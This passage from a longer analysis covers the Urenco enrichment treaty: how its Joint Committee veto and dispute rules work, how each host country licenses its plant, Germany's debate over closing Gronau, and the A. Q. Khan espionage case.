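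If all three representatives vote yes, the committee can attach conditions and put them in a directive. The shipment still needs national permits. For exports beyond the European Union, the Dutch government requires an export licence and a formal assurance from the receiving government about civil use, physical protection and any re-export, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Milieu en Wonen* (2019). The Netherlands could therefore stop this shipment either in the committee or by refusing the export licence, while Britain and Germany could stop it only in the committee.

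If Britain votes no, the committee has no decision, even if the other two governments agree. Article II does not require Britain to give reasons, and it does not provide for an appeal to ministers. It also sets no deadline after which a proposal passes, so a government can block one by asking for more time. Urenco can change the proposal, perhaps by adding stricter inspection, and bring it back, but the uranium stays where it is as long as Britain refuses.

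Once the committee has approved a proposal, the unanimity rule makes the approval hard to reverse. If the German government came to regret the approval five years later, it could not withdraw it alone, because cancelling it would take a new decision with all three votes. A government with the plant on its soil might still refuse the next licence, but the other governments could not.

This makes the first approval important, particularly if it is broad. In 2017 the German government told the Bundestag that the committee discussed the non-proliferation aspects of Urenco's deliveries in the United States but did not approve them case by case. A representative with doubts about one American customer could apparently raise them only in general discussion, and could not block a delivery by withholding a vote on it.

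### What the committee does not control

Urenco's ordinary business is outside the committee's remit. In March 2026, in the Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company*, the German government described the committee's role as joint supervision of Urenco for non-proliferation purposes and said it otherwise regarded economic decisions as the company's own. The Dutch government, which owns a third of the company, took the same position in 2019. It told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that Urenco's management concludes the contracts and that the state, as shareholder, does not see them.

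Trade with Russia shows the limits of the committee's power. Urenco stopped its dealings there after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The German environment ministry called this a voluntary step and said that no law at the time would have let the government force it, according to a passage that opposition members quoted to the Bundestag in 2026. Uranium exports need the committee's consent, but Article II gives it no power over what the company buys. The German government also said it had never had non-proliferation objections to the earlier exports of depleted uranium to Russia.

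The committee also has little power over what happens inside the three countries. Its votes on exports and transfers cover only what leaves their combined territory, so a shipment from Almelo to Gronau needs no such vote. National authorities license and police the plants.

A government can go further on its own soil because the ban on competing with Urenco covers only commercial enrichment. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) points out that the committee has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member or attach conditions to their supply. If Britain tried to build a separate military plant, its partners' best means of stopping it would be to tell their representatives at ETC, the centrifuge maker, to vote against supplying the centrifuges. That vote would technically be an internal company matter,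 and the panel doubts the public would see much of it.

### Ways out of a deadlock

Article VIII provides a procedure for disputes about what the treaty means or how the governments apply it. Suppose a Dutch utility orders more enrichment and Dutch investors provide the missing money, but Germany refuses to approve a site for the new plant. The Netherlands could argue that Article III requires the company to fill the order and that Germany's refusal makes this impossible.

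The dispute would go first to the Joint Committee, which must try to reach a friendly settlement. Its members would be the same three representatives who had just failed to agree. If they failed again, the governments would try to settle the matter directly. After that the Netherlands could ask for arbitration.

In a dispute between two governments, each appoints one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a chairman. If all three governments are involved, the two on the same side jointly appoint one arbitrator. The governments have two months to name their arbitrators, and the chairman must be in place within three months. If anyone misses a deadline, any government in the dispute can ask the President of the European Court of Human Rights to make the appointment. The arbitrators decide by majority, and nobody can appeal.

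However, any other government can prevent arbitration by objecting on security grounds. In the example, Germany could block the case against itself, and so could Britain. The treaty has no way to test whether an objection is genuine, and because so much about centrifuges is classified, a government that expected to lose could usually find a reason to object. Arbitration is therefore possible only when all three governments accept it.

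Arbitration would also be little use against most refusals. Arbitrators can rule on a breach of the treaty, but Article II does not say when a government must vote yes, so a government that votes no simply because it dislikes an export has probably not breached the treaty.

The governments did not use the dispute procedures during at least one difficult period. In March 2015 the German government said, in the Bundestag's *Verkauf von Uranfabriken der URENCO* (2015), that no treaty body had met in a consultation or dispute-settlement role in the previous three years. Those years included the quarrel over control rights and the planned sale of Urenco. The governments had dealt with the quarrel in ordinary committee sessions and in separate talks with the shareholders.

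The governments could also have amended the treaty, but that requires unanimity twice. Under Article XIII, any government or the committee may propose an amendment, which the committee must approve and each government must then accept in writing. It takes effect 30 days after the Dutch government receives all three acceptances. During the sale talks, the governments chose to leave the treaty unchanged and planned a memorandum of understanding to go with it.

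Private shareholders seem to have complicated matters further. After the minister wrote to parliament about the sale, Socialist Party members concluded that a single private party on the German side could block a change to a treaty between three countries. In a Tweede Kamer document, they asked how the government meant to end the impasse. Article XIII gives shareholders no vote on amendments, so the members may have been thinking of changes to the company's own agreements, which RWE and E.ON would have had to sign.

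A government's last option is to withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. All three governments must then promptly negotiate the consequences. Article XV does not specify what happens to the departing country's shares or to a plant on its territory. The three can also end the treaty by unanimous consent, in which case Article XVI requires a protocol that disposes of the assets and liabilities.

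Under Article XVII, the duties on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards continue after a state withdraws, along with the security procedures and inspection arrangements made under them, until the parties agree on replacements. Article II does not continue, so a government that left could apparently choose sites for new plants and export enriched uranium without asking its former partners, as long as it respected the surviving duties.

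This gives all three governments a reason to use the veto sparingly. If one became frustrated enough to leave, the others would lose their vote on its exports and have to rely on its general promises. It would also lose its vote on their exports.

### What parliaments learn

Much of what is public about the committee's recent work comes from written questions by opposition members of the Bundestag, mostly from the Left party. In 2017 they asked which German ministry sends the representative, and the government replied only that the economics ministry had the lead. In an earlier answer, it had said that the Foreign Office also regularly attends. Other ministries can join when a subject concerns them. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which licenses and supervises the Gronau plant, does not participate directly in the sessions because it is not a party to the treaty.

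The committee met on 20 March 2013, according to the Bundestag's *Möglicher Börsengang der Urananreicherungsfirma URENCO* (2013). The answers also list ordinary sessions on 16 October 2013 and 1 April 2014, and another meeting on 9 December 2014. These dates suggest about two meetings a year, though the government may not have listed every session in 2014. Security breaches at Urenco's British operations are reported to a separate Security Working Group, according to a British written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. The group consists of regulators from the three countries, France and the United States, with representatives of Urenco and ETC.

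The committee's discussions are secret. The three governments agreed on strict confidentiality when they set up the committee, and none of them may pass on information from it without the consent of the other two. This rule came up in 2017, when members of the Bundestag cited an American report that the committee had accepted a legal opinion in 2005 on supplying certain American reactors. The United States planned to use these reactors to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts nuclear warheads. The German government replied that it had no such opinion. It would not comment on any document that might have been before the committee, and said it had been unable to get its partners' consent in the time available.

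The Dutch parliament learned more about the proposed sale. In May 2013 the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, sent it the list of control rights, and in December it held a public hearing. The following month he promised that the government would take no irreversible steps and would seek parliament's approval for its position in the talks where appropriate. The German government sent nobody to the hearing and learned about it from Dutch officials.

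In February 2013 the German government said it saw no reason to involve the public further, according to the Bundestag's *Verkauf der URENCO* (2013). It said the same about parliament that September and again in December 2014. One of its arguments was that Germany, unlike the Netherlands, owned no shares. This was a weak reason for telling parliament less, because a government's vote on the committee doesn't depend on owning shares, and it would no longer apply if Germany now bought the shares.

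Dutch openness has limits too. When Britain asked Urenco in June 2026 to help it make fuel for military reactors, the Dutch foreign minister sent parliament a letter of six short paragraphs, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026). He stated that Urenco was bound to cooperate and that this was compatible with international law, but he did not mention the Joint Committee. An accompanying memo, quoted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, added that further details could not be made public.

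British ministers have been equally brief. In 1978 a Labour member, Leo Abse, asked whether Benn would use Britain's veto to stop enriched uranium going to Brazil. Benn's reply began "There is no need for a veto" (Hansard, 1978). He was satisfied with the conditions the three governments had negotiated with Brazil.

### Is the veto worth its cost?

The veto mattered most to a partner that feared the other two might combine against it. With majority voting, Britain and West Germany could have sent jointly developed technology abroad over Dutch objections. The Netherlands has also publicly threatened to use its veto. Shortly after Prime Minister Gordon Brown raised the possibility of selling Britain's third of Urenco, a parliamentary exchange with the Dutch economics minister included a statement that the Netherlands would, if necessary, use its veto in the committee to stop a partner from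 selling its shares (Van der Hoeven, 2009). The minister confirmed that nobody had contacted the Dutch government before Brown raised the possibility.

The drawback of unanimity is that fewer proposals pass. Suppose, for illustration, that each government independently approves 90 per cent of the proposals it sees. All three would then approve 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, while at least two of them would approve about 97 per cent. A fourth government with the same approval rate would lower the unanimous figure to 66 per cent, and a fifth to 59. Real governments influence one another and Urenco can adjust a proposal before it reaches them, so the actual loss is probably smaller, but each new member with a veto still makes agreement harder.

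This drawback is worth accepting for exports and transfers of technology. A mistaken approval can permanently give another government centrifuge designs, whereas a mistaken refusal loses a contract that may come back in another form.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from inaction. If one country guards its plant badly, the other two need that country's vote before the committee can order stricter procedures. All three did agree to a security review in 1979, but Khan had left more than three years earlier.

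It is hard to show that unanimity has generally made the committee slow. Urenco's growth since 1970 would have been difficult if governments had regularly withheld their votes. The stalled share sale is the clearest public case of deadlock, and it is far from obvious that a sale would have been better. There may have been many other refusals, but the confidentiality rule makes them impossible to count.

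Secrecy is the more serious complaint, because members of parliament cannot hold a minister responsible for a vote they do not know about, and a minister who would rather not answer can say that the other two governments have not yet consented to disclosure. Confidential talks do let a government drop an objection without public embarrassment, and some of the papers must contain technical secrets. But publishing the date of a meeting, its main subjects and the result of a vote would not help anyone build a centrifuge.

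## Three plants under three national laws

The Joint Committee approves where Urenco builds its plants and what leaves the three countries, but it does not license the plants or inspect their safety. Each host state does both alone, under its own nuclear law. Because the governments gave Urenco no immunity, a host can also fine, restrict or close its plant. Germany has come closest to closing one.

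### Two sites first, and Gronau later

When the three countries merged their centrifuge projects, each had spent more than ten years on design and testing and was ready to build a pilot plant, as Chamberlain recalled in *The Urenco enrichment plants* (1977). Britain built its pilot plant at Capenhurst, where it already had a diffusion plant, and the Dutch and West Germans both built theirs at Almelo. According to Urenco, enrichment at Almelo began in 1973, and the company supplied its first customer in 1975 from the pilot plants in Britain and the Netherlands. A company brochure in the archive of the Laka Foundation describes plans for two larger plants, each of which was to reach its full capacity of 200 tonnes a year in 1978. The company hoped to have a total capacity of 2,000 tonnes a year by 1982.

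West Germany had no enrichment plant under the treaty on its own soil until Gronau opened in 1985. Until then, Urenco's only German site was a centrifuge laboratory at Jülich, west of Cologne, according to Sofa Münster's *Urenco* (2021), a study by a group that campaigns for an immediate end to nuclear power. A federally owned company had developed centrifuges there since 1964 with Gernot Zippe's help. Citing the federal government, the study adds that Uranit, which held the German third of Urenco, received about DM 139 million of federal money up to 1979 towards the plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in Britain.

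Bannink vaguely cites "political reasons", and the most likely one is the fear of a West German bomb. The Treaty of Almelo did not bar enrichment in West Germany. By the end of the 1970s, when Gronau was chosen as the site, the country had ratified the NPT and Urenco had run plants elsewhere for several years, so a German plant was easier to justify. The Gronau plant is about 40 kilometres from Almelo. The state government licensed a large expansion in 2005, and Urenco carried it out in stages from 2008, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service.

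### Who licenses each plant

| | Almelo | Capenhurst | Gronau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety authority | Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ANVS) | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, under federal supervision |
| Main statute | Nuclear Energy Act 1963 | Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | Atomic Energy Act 1959 |

In Germany, the state ministry licenses and inspects the Gronau plant. The federal government told the Bundestag in March 2026 that it checks whether the state applies the Atomic Energy Act lawfully and sensibly. Under the German constitution, the federal government can also give the state binding instructions, so if it buys a third of Urenco, it will be able to instruct the regulator of a company it partly owns.

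Gronau's main licence dates from 14 February 2005. *Genehmigungsbescheid Nr. 7/6 UAG* (2005), issued by the Ministerium für Verkehr, Energie und Landesplanung des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen, sets conditions for construction, fire protection and radiation protection, among other things. The plant undergoes a full safety review every ten years. The latest review assessed its condition in June 2021, but the final expert reports did not reach the state ministry until March 2025. If inspectors find that the plant departs from its licence, the ministry can give the operator direct orders, and the Act allows it to halt operations.

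The Dutch and British authorities have similar powers. ANVS licenses and inspects Almelo. ONR grants Capenhurst its site licence, can stop dangerous work by serving a notice, and can prosecute the operator, in which case a court sets the fine. None of the three authorities needs the other two governments' agreement to act. But a large fine in one country would cost all the shareholders money, including the governments of the other two.

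These powers mostly concern safety. To close a plant that meets its licence conditions, a host would normally need a new law.

### The German attempt to close Gronau

Germany's phase-out laws of 2002 and 2011 set an end date for nuclear power stations but left out enrichment and fuel manufacture. The last reactors shut in April 2023, but Gronau still enriches uranium for customers abroad. Campaigners call this a gap in the law. In June 2016 a conference of Germany's environment ministers asked the federal government to extend the phase-out to Gronau and a fuel factory at Lingen in Lower Saxony.

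The federal environment ministry commissioned two legal opinions. In the main one, *Rechtsgutachten zur Möglichkeit einer Beendigung der Urananreicherung und der Brennelementefertigung* (2017), Ewer and Thienel concluded that a closure law would very probably be constitutional. They classed it as a new limit on the use of property, not an expropriation. They argued that protecting life and health from the remaining nuclear risk outweighed the owners' interest, and that the owners had always known parliament might change its mind about nuclear technology.

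Parliament would still have to treat Urenco fairly. Ewer and Thienel thought a ban could not take effect while German power stations were running and would have to take account of Urenco's delivery contracts, which then ran to 2030. Urenco would also need a chance to earn a reasonable profit. Parliament could shorten the transition period by paying compensation, but could not eliminate it altogether.

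Urenco replied that it was analysing the report and said, "There is no new policy on this subject." It pointed out that the phase-out law did not cover enrichment and that Gronau had a permanent operating licence. Both points were correct, but they described the existing law, which a closure act would change.

The lawyer Herbert Posser gave a fuller rebuttal in *Keine rechtskonforme Möglichkeit einer Beendigung der Urananreicherung und Brennelementeproduktion* (2018). He argued that Ewer and Thienel could not rely on the Constitutional Court's 2016 judgment, which largely upheld the phase-out of nuclear power stations, because that case concerned speeding up an exit the industry had already accepted, whereas nobody had agreed to end enrichment. He also argued that an enrichment plant is far less dangerous than a nuclear power station. It has no chain reaction and no hot reactor core, and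 by his figures all the uranium Gronau is allowed to handle is less than a hundred-thousandth as radioactive as the contents of a reactor.

Ewer answered the point about risk at a parliamentary hearing in October 2018, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 20. Sitzung* (2018). He accepted that enrichment was less dangerous than running a reactor but thought this made no difference, because the court had let parliament reassess nuclear risks without new evidence and take public acceptance into account. His reading seems the better one, though no court has tested it on an enrichment plant.

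The lawyers also disagreed about how much of its investment in Gronau Urenco had recovered. Konrad's companion opinion of the same title, which dealt with claims by foreign investors, reported the ministry's view that the company had recovered all or nearly all of the money. Posser said a considerable part was still outstanding. The amount outstanding affects how long a transition Urenco could demand. Urenco is now fitting more modern centrifuges in existing space at Gronau, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco doubles expansion plans for uranium enrichment in the Netherlands*, and each new investment strengthens its claim to time or compensation.

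A federal purchase of the German third might weaken the company's claim. Ewer and Thienel explain that companies wholly controlled by the German state cannot invoke the constitutional right to property, and that the Constitutional Court has not settled whether companies controlled by foreign states generally can. Part of the difficulty is that no private individuals own such companies, even indirectly. The shareholders of RWE and E.ON now indirectly own a third of Urenco, but after a purchase governments would own all of it.

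The hearing concerned a bill from the Greens. According to Wiesendahl, another lawyer who opposed closure, it would have ended operating rights at the end of 2022. The Left had proposed closing both factories and banning exports of nuclear fuel. Friedrich Däuble, a former German ambassador to the UN organisations in Vienna, warned the committee that closure could harm German diplomacy. He said Germany had been able to play a central part in the nuclear talks with Iran because it could draw on the expertise of Urenco and ETC. The other parties rejected the proposals.

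The environment ministry, which had commissioned the opinions on closing Gronau, later set out its own position in *Urananreicherung und BE-Fertigung*. It said a closure law would be extremely complex and could not be ready soon, partly because of compensation and existing delivery contracts. It also described Urenco's ownership by three nations and its spread over three countries as an international model for non-proliferation, which was a political reason to keep Gronau open.

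### Closure and the treaty

A German law closing the enrichment plant would very probably break the Treaty of Almelo, because Article I obliges the governments to promote the joint enterprises and their operation. Ewer and Thienel read this as a duty to make every reasonable effort, without any guarantee of success. On that reading, Germany would be in breach if parliament banned enrichment, but not if protesters blocked the plant's gates.

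The law would still take effect in Germany, where the treaty ranks as an ordinary federal statute and a later statute overrides an earlier one. The Joint Committee would not have a vote. Article II lets it respond to technical or economic developments that harm the business, but Ewer and Thienel do not think this covers a law that one member passes deliberately. The committee can direct the enterprises but not the governments. Ewer and Thienel think Germany's only procedural duty to its partners would be to warn them early, as a matter of good faith.

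Germany could avoid breaking the Treaty of Almelo by first withdrawing from it, on one year's notice. Posser objected that this would not be enough, because Urenco's business rests on four treaties. He said the Treaty of Cardiff with France also contains a duty to make it easier to build and run enrichment plants, and that Germany cannot leave that treaty before 2036. The earliest Germany could be out of all four, he said, is 2042. Ewer and Thienel had examined only the Treaty of Almelo, as the ministry had asked. Dörte Fouquet, a lawyer who supported closure, told the hearing that Germany should leave all the treaties in an orderly way. Posser's objection is serious for a government that wants to keep its word, but it would not make a closure law invalid in Germany.

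If Germany closed Gronau without withdrawing from the treaty, Britain and the Netherlands could demand that it restore the right to enrich. They could claim for their own losses, such as smaller dividends. Claiming for the operator's losses would be harder, because Urenco Deutschland is a German company and a state can normally bring such claims only for its own nationals. The two states could also take the dispute to arbitration, unless a government objected on security grounds. They could together suspend or end the treaty, but this would be a weak penalty for a partner that had already given up enrichment.

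Until 1985, West Germany sat on the Joint Committee without a plant of its own. Ewer and Thienel doubted that it would make sense for Germany to stay on the committee without one, but a German government that closed Gronau might want to keep its vote because it still cared where centrifuges go.

### What the other two would lose

If Gronau closed, Britain and the Netherlands would lose a good deal of capacity. Sofa Münster put the plant's capacity in 2021 at about 3,850 tonnes of separative work a year, about a fifth of the group's total of roughly 18,600. World Nuclear News reported that Urenco had committed to 2.5 million SWU (2,500 tonnes) a year of new capacity worldwide, so closing Gronau would more than cancel the expansion. Almelo has a capacity of 5,000 tonnes, according to Urenco's *The Netherlands*, and could not quickly take over Gronau's work.

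Closing Gronau might lead to a larger loss at Jülich, where ETC does its central research and makes some of its centrifuges. Posser warned that Jülich could close as a result. ETC also has sites at Almelo, at Capenhurst, and at Tricastin in France, so it would keep the know-how but might lose some of its specialists.

If Gronau shut, the partners could still enrich uranium at Almelo and Capenhurst. Each of the three plants takes in natural uranium and produces enriched uranium for reactor fuel, without depending on another plant for any stage of the process. If the governments had split a cascade between two countries, either host could have stopped all enrichment by closing its half.

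This protects the partners if a host gives up enrichment, but not if it seizes its plant. The host has a complete working plant on its territory, with uranium in the machines and trained staff to run them, and its police can reach the site first. The other governments could stop ETC from supplying new centrifuges, but those already installed would keep running. The machines' sealed design would be less of an obstacle to a host than to a foreign country, because all three hosts also have an ETC site. To prevent a seizure, the partners rely on promises, inspections that would reveal it, and what a host would lose by breaking with its allies.

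### How far each host may enrich

The plants are also becoming less alike. Gronau is allowed to deliver uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent, although Konrad says the plant can reach 6 per cent. In March 2026 the German government knew of no plan by Urenco for a HALEU plant in Germany or the Netherlands. Urenco is building a new centrifuge hall at Almelo for ordinary reactor fuel.

Britain awarded Urenco £196 million in May 2024 for a commercial plant at Capenhurst to make HALEU, the fuel that many advanced reactor designs need, according to the UK Government's *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use* (2026). With Urenco's own money, the investment comes to about £400 million, and the plant should start commercial operation in 2031. At the time of the statement, Russia was the only commercial supplier of HALEU, and Britain wanted an alternative for itself and its allies.

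HALEU needs less further enrichment to reach weapons grade than ordinary reactor fuel does. The natural uranium needed for one kilogram of weapons-grade material yields about 4.6 kilograms of HALEU at 19.75 per cent. Making that HALEU takes about 174 SWU, or 90 per cent of the enrichment work needed for the weapons-grade kilogram, compared with just over two thirds for reactor fuel.

Germany and the Netherlands probably had a say in where the HALEU plant would be built through the Joint Committee, though no vote is public. Once the plant is running, ONR alone will be responsible for its safety licence, and Britain will have a stock of uranium on its soil that is much closer to weapons grade than anything Gronau may deliver.

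## Keeping the technology secret, and how A. Q. Khan took it

Each host state guards the centrifuge secrets on its own territory, just as it licenses its own plant. The three governments agreed on common rules in Article V of the treaty and in its second annex, but each applies them through its own security agency, police and courts. In the 1970s the Dutch government failed to protect these secrets. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took knowledge back to Pakistan that saved the country considerable time in building its own enrichment plant.

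### The common rules

Article V makes Annex II binding and extends it to papers the governments had already exchanged under an interim agreement signed on the same day as the treaty. The annex, about three pages long in the UK government's printing, protects classified material that one government passes to another and any results of the joint work that the partners choose to classify. This protection covers equipment as well as documents.

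The annex matches four grades of secrecy across the three countries, so that a document marked *Geheim* in Bonn gets the same protection as one marked Secret in London. A government that receives a document adds its own equivalent mark, and may not lower or remove the grade without the consent of the government that sent it. Documents cross borders by diplomatic bag or another secure route that the security agencies have agreed on. The Joint Committee directs how to grade the results of joint work, which have no single country of origin.

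Each government protects this material as it protects its own secrets of the same grade. It must also meet "principles and minimum standards" that the three governments agreed but that are not in the treaty. Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, told the Commons in December 1979 that, under one of the rules, citizens of a fourth country could see confidential information only if the Joint Committee expressly agreed (Hansard, 1979).

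The annex is most detailed on visits. If a German engineer wants to see a restricted area at Almelo:

1. The engineer must already hold a German clearance for that grade of secrecy.
2. The German security agency accredits the engineer in writing, and states what the accreditation covers, how long it lasts and the highest grade the engineer may see.
3. The agency sends this to its Dutch counterpart in advance, and gives notice of each visit and the subjects it will cover.
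4. The Dutch agency tells whoever controls entry to the site.

The annex contains much less about people who work at a site every day. It has no paragraph on contractors or on how a country should vet its own staff. If a Dutch laboratory did centrifuge research under a Dutch contract, the Dutch government decided whom the laboratory could employ, subject to the unpublished standards.

If material from one country leaks in another, the country of origin must be told "without delay". If the leak concerns joint results, the Joint Committee must be told. These duties apply as soon as a government reasonably suspects a leak. The country where the leak happened is then solely responsible for the investigation and any prosecution. Its partners may send it evidence, and it must tell them whether it prosecuted and with what result.

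The Joint Committee could ask any of the three security agencies for a report, but the annex did not require regular reports or let one country inspect another's security. Britain and West Germany therefore depended on the Netherlands both to notice a leak on Dutch soil and to admit it.

### How Khan got access

Khan had come to Europe to study metallurgy. In 1972 he took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam research laboratory belonging to the engineering group VMF-Stork. FDO was a subcontractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in the joint project.

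In October 1979, the Dutch interior minister explained Khan's clearance to parliament's intelligence committee (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten*, 1979). The economics ministry, which was responsible for the centrifuge project's security, had given Khan's job a low sensitivity grade. For that grade, the domestic security service, the BVD, checked official records, and it found nothing against him. The minister said Khan's metal studies were connected with the centrifuge but did not bring him into contact with vital information.

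The BVD had tailored its check to the ministry's description of Khan's job, but his work went beyond that description. In the autumn of 1974 he spent two weeks inside the enrichment plant at Almelo translating documents, which by most accounts were German reports on a newer type of centrifuge. The minister told the committee that this work had since come to light, which suggests that the BVD did not know about it when it might have mattered.

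A German engineer would have needed written accreditation from Bonn to see such papers at Almelo, but Khan already worked in the Dutch part of the project, and his employer and the plant could arrange his visit between themselves. As a Pakistani citizen, he also needed the Joint Committee's consent, but Lamont told the Commons that nobody had asked for it. If the Dutch had asked, Britain or West Germany could have refused.

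Khan may have had a better opportunity to learn centrifuge secrets in his everyday job at FDO than during his two weeks at Almelo. The Dutch radio programme *Argos* later obtained a secret government report from July 1979 on what he could have learned at FDO. An account of the broadcast on the website Kernenergie in Nederland concludes that he had ample access there to an advanced centrifuge, the 4M. If that is right, the economics ministry had misjudged how much access his job gave him, and stricter control of visits to Almelo would not have been enough to protect the technology.

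### The warnings

The first known warning came from Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO. In 1975 he telephoned the parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing seemed to happen, he called again. The interior ministry's review of how the state had treated him, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), accepts that he made both calls but could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

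The authorities were also concerned that year, because they knew Khan had shown a special interest in certain parts of the project. The BVD looked into him a second time but did not find that he had obtained vital information. Shortly afterwards, around December 1975, Khan went to Pakistan on leave and did not return. According to Lamont, nobody told the Joint Committee that he had left.

At that point Dutch officials could perhaps still argue that they had no "reasonable suspicion" to report, but they could not after 9 September 1976. On that day Veerman told the directors of FDO's parent company what he suspected, with a BVD official in the room. He said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once.

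In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman from Pakistan and asked for photographs of things that were state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. In 1979 he told the BVD that a director had asked him for the letter several times and had said it would be better to burn it, because it could endanger the firm if the police got it. Veerman is the only source for this part of the story, but he did keep Khan's letters and gave the BVD the originals that year.

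In October 1977, FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, saying it had too little work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded in 2020 that the dismissal was probably connected with his warnings. His experience points to a gap in Annex II, which covers reports between governments but does not provide a way for a contractor's employee to warn them, even though the contractor may have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

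The Netherlands' partners learned of the case much later. In April 1979, 31 months after Veerman's meeting with the BVD official, Britain asked for a full report to the Joint Committee. The press had by then taken up the story. The committee normally met about four times a year, according to Lamont, so Dutch representatives probably sat through about ten meetings without raising the matter. The Dutch gave an interim report in June 1979 and sent Britain the full one, in confidence, in October. In December, Lamont said Britain had still received "no satisfactory explanation" for the delay.

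Tam Dalyell, the Labour member who had pressed ministers on the case for months, suspected that people in The Hague had kept it secret because it was embarrassing. A less damning possibility is that officials did not fully understand the significance of what Khan was doing. The Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, said in January 1980 that the Dutch report examined this question (Hansard (1980)). The BVD's failure to find any loss in 1975 makes some misunderstanding believable, but it is a poor excuse for the years after September 1976, because the annex required a report on suspicion alone.

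The silence also did practical harm. Pakistan still had to buy specialised equipment abroad, some of it from Britain. Dalyell argued that if British officials had known about Khan, they would have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, a kind of electrical power supply. Britain put these inverters under export control only in November 1978. Lamont pointed out that they also had ordinary industrial uses, and that a firm broke no law by exporting goods that needed no licence. But those ordinary uses strengthen Dalyell's case, because when an item looks harmless, officials need to know who might want it and why.

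### The Dutch inquiry

A working group of officials from several ministries completed its report on 4 October 1979. Thatcher told the Commons that the Dutch government had sent a version to its parliament on 29 February 1980 and had expressed deep regret for what had happened (Hansard 1980).

In the published version, the working group said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately retained secret information or passed it to a foreign power, but it considered it plausible that Pakistan had acquired sensitive enrichment knowledge through him and saved a good deal of time as a result. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, officials had reported in secret in July 1979 that Khan had obtained parts of the 4M technology. The version that parliament received did not mention the 4M.

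This makes the interior minister's evidence to the intelligence committee look worse. On 24 October 1979, three months after the secret finding about the 4M, he told the committee that Khan's job had not brought him into contact with vital information, though he added that nobody could yet be certain what Khan had obtained.

The ministries released the full 1979 text only in 2005, and an Amsterdam archive now hosts it as the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005). Brinkhorst (2005) sent parliament the annexes that December and explained in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* that the government had blacked out company names, personal names not already public, and anything that might help proliferation.

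The intelligence committee disliked that the government had officials looking for mistakes that officials had made, and would have preferred independent outsiders. It was right about that, but it was hardly independent itself. Its chairman, Joop den Uyl, had been prime minister for most of Khan's time at FDO. Another of its four members, Ruud Lubbers, had been responsible for the centrifuge project's security as economics minister when Khan went to Almelo and when Khan left the country.

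The committee also questioned the division of responsibility between ministries, under which the economics ministry was responsible for the security of the project and the interior ministry only for the quality of the BVD's checks. The committee could not find such a sharp division in the royal decree on the security services. The minister replied that it came from a separate 1949 instruction. Under this arrangement, the BVD could do its own part correctly while Khan worked in a post that required a much stricter check.

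### The trial

An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence on 14 November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information. The conviction was overturned on appeal because it was unclear whether he had received the summons. A member of parliament later said that the authorities had sent it to the wrong address. In June 1986 prosecutors decided not to try him again, on the ground that too much time had passed.

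So no appeal court ruled on whether Khan had done what the prosecutors alleged. Courts acquitted FDO and another Dutch company, Van Doorne's Transmissie, in 1984, but Khan's friend and business partner Henk Slebos received a twelve-month sentence in 1985 for illegal exports. The Dutch government barred Khan from the country but let him in at least three times on humanitarian grounds.

Under Annex II, Britain and West Germany had no say in any of this, even if the secrets had come from them. They could supply evidence and learn the outcome.

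Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme. A summary of a 2004 report on Khan and Urenco, published by Laka, describes how centrifuge technology, knowledge and materials later travelled from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

### Did the Americans let him go?

In 2005 Lubbers, who had by then also been prime minister for twelve years, said that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had played a part in leaving Khan free. Members of parliament gave different versions of his claim in a January 2006 debate, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. Van Baalen, a Liberal, understood him to mean that the CIA might have wanted to follow Khan. Blom, of the Labour Party, cited press reports that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and had assumed there was no need to prosecute. Van Velzen, a Socialist, had heard that the Americans asked the Dutch to arrest Khan one moment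 and to release him the next.

The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, denied any American influence. According to Van Velzen, Donner first said he had learned this from the files, then admitted months later that the criminal file no longer existed. The interior ministry's 2021 review found that only the record of the court hearing and the judgment had survived. State archive inspectors thought in 2005 that the rest had probably been destroyed under the normal rules, but they could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and not returned it.

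Lubbers was well placed to know, since his ministry was in charge of the project's security in 1975. That also gave him an interest in saying that somebody else made the decision. He spoke thirty years after the events, and the 1979 report of the committee on which he sat does not mention the Americans. His claim may be true, but it rests on his memory alone, with no documents to support it.

An American request, if there was one, might explain why Khan wasn't arrested in 1975 or retried in 1986. It can't explain why the economics ministry gave his job a low grade in 1972, or why the Joint Committee wasn't asked about him, because nobody suspected him yet.

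Parts of Veerman's story are also uncertain. He told the police in 1980 that he had alerted his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but the working group dated his first warning to September 1976. The anonymous calls of 1975 may partly explain the difference. Veerman remembered about 30 interviews with the BVD and the police, but the surviving BVD file shows three with the BVD, and a police record mentions three or four. The ministry found no evidence that the BVD had intimidated him, but it could not check his account of being pressured for a day when he was questioned as a witness in 1983, because the court file was gone.

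### What the governments tightened

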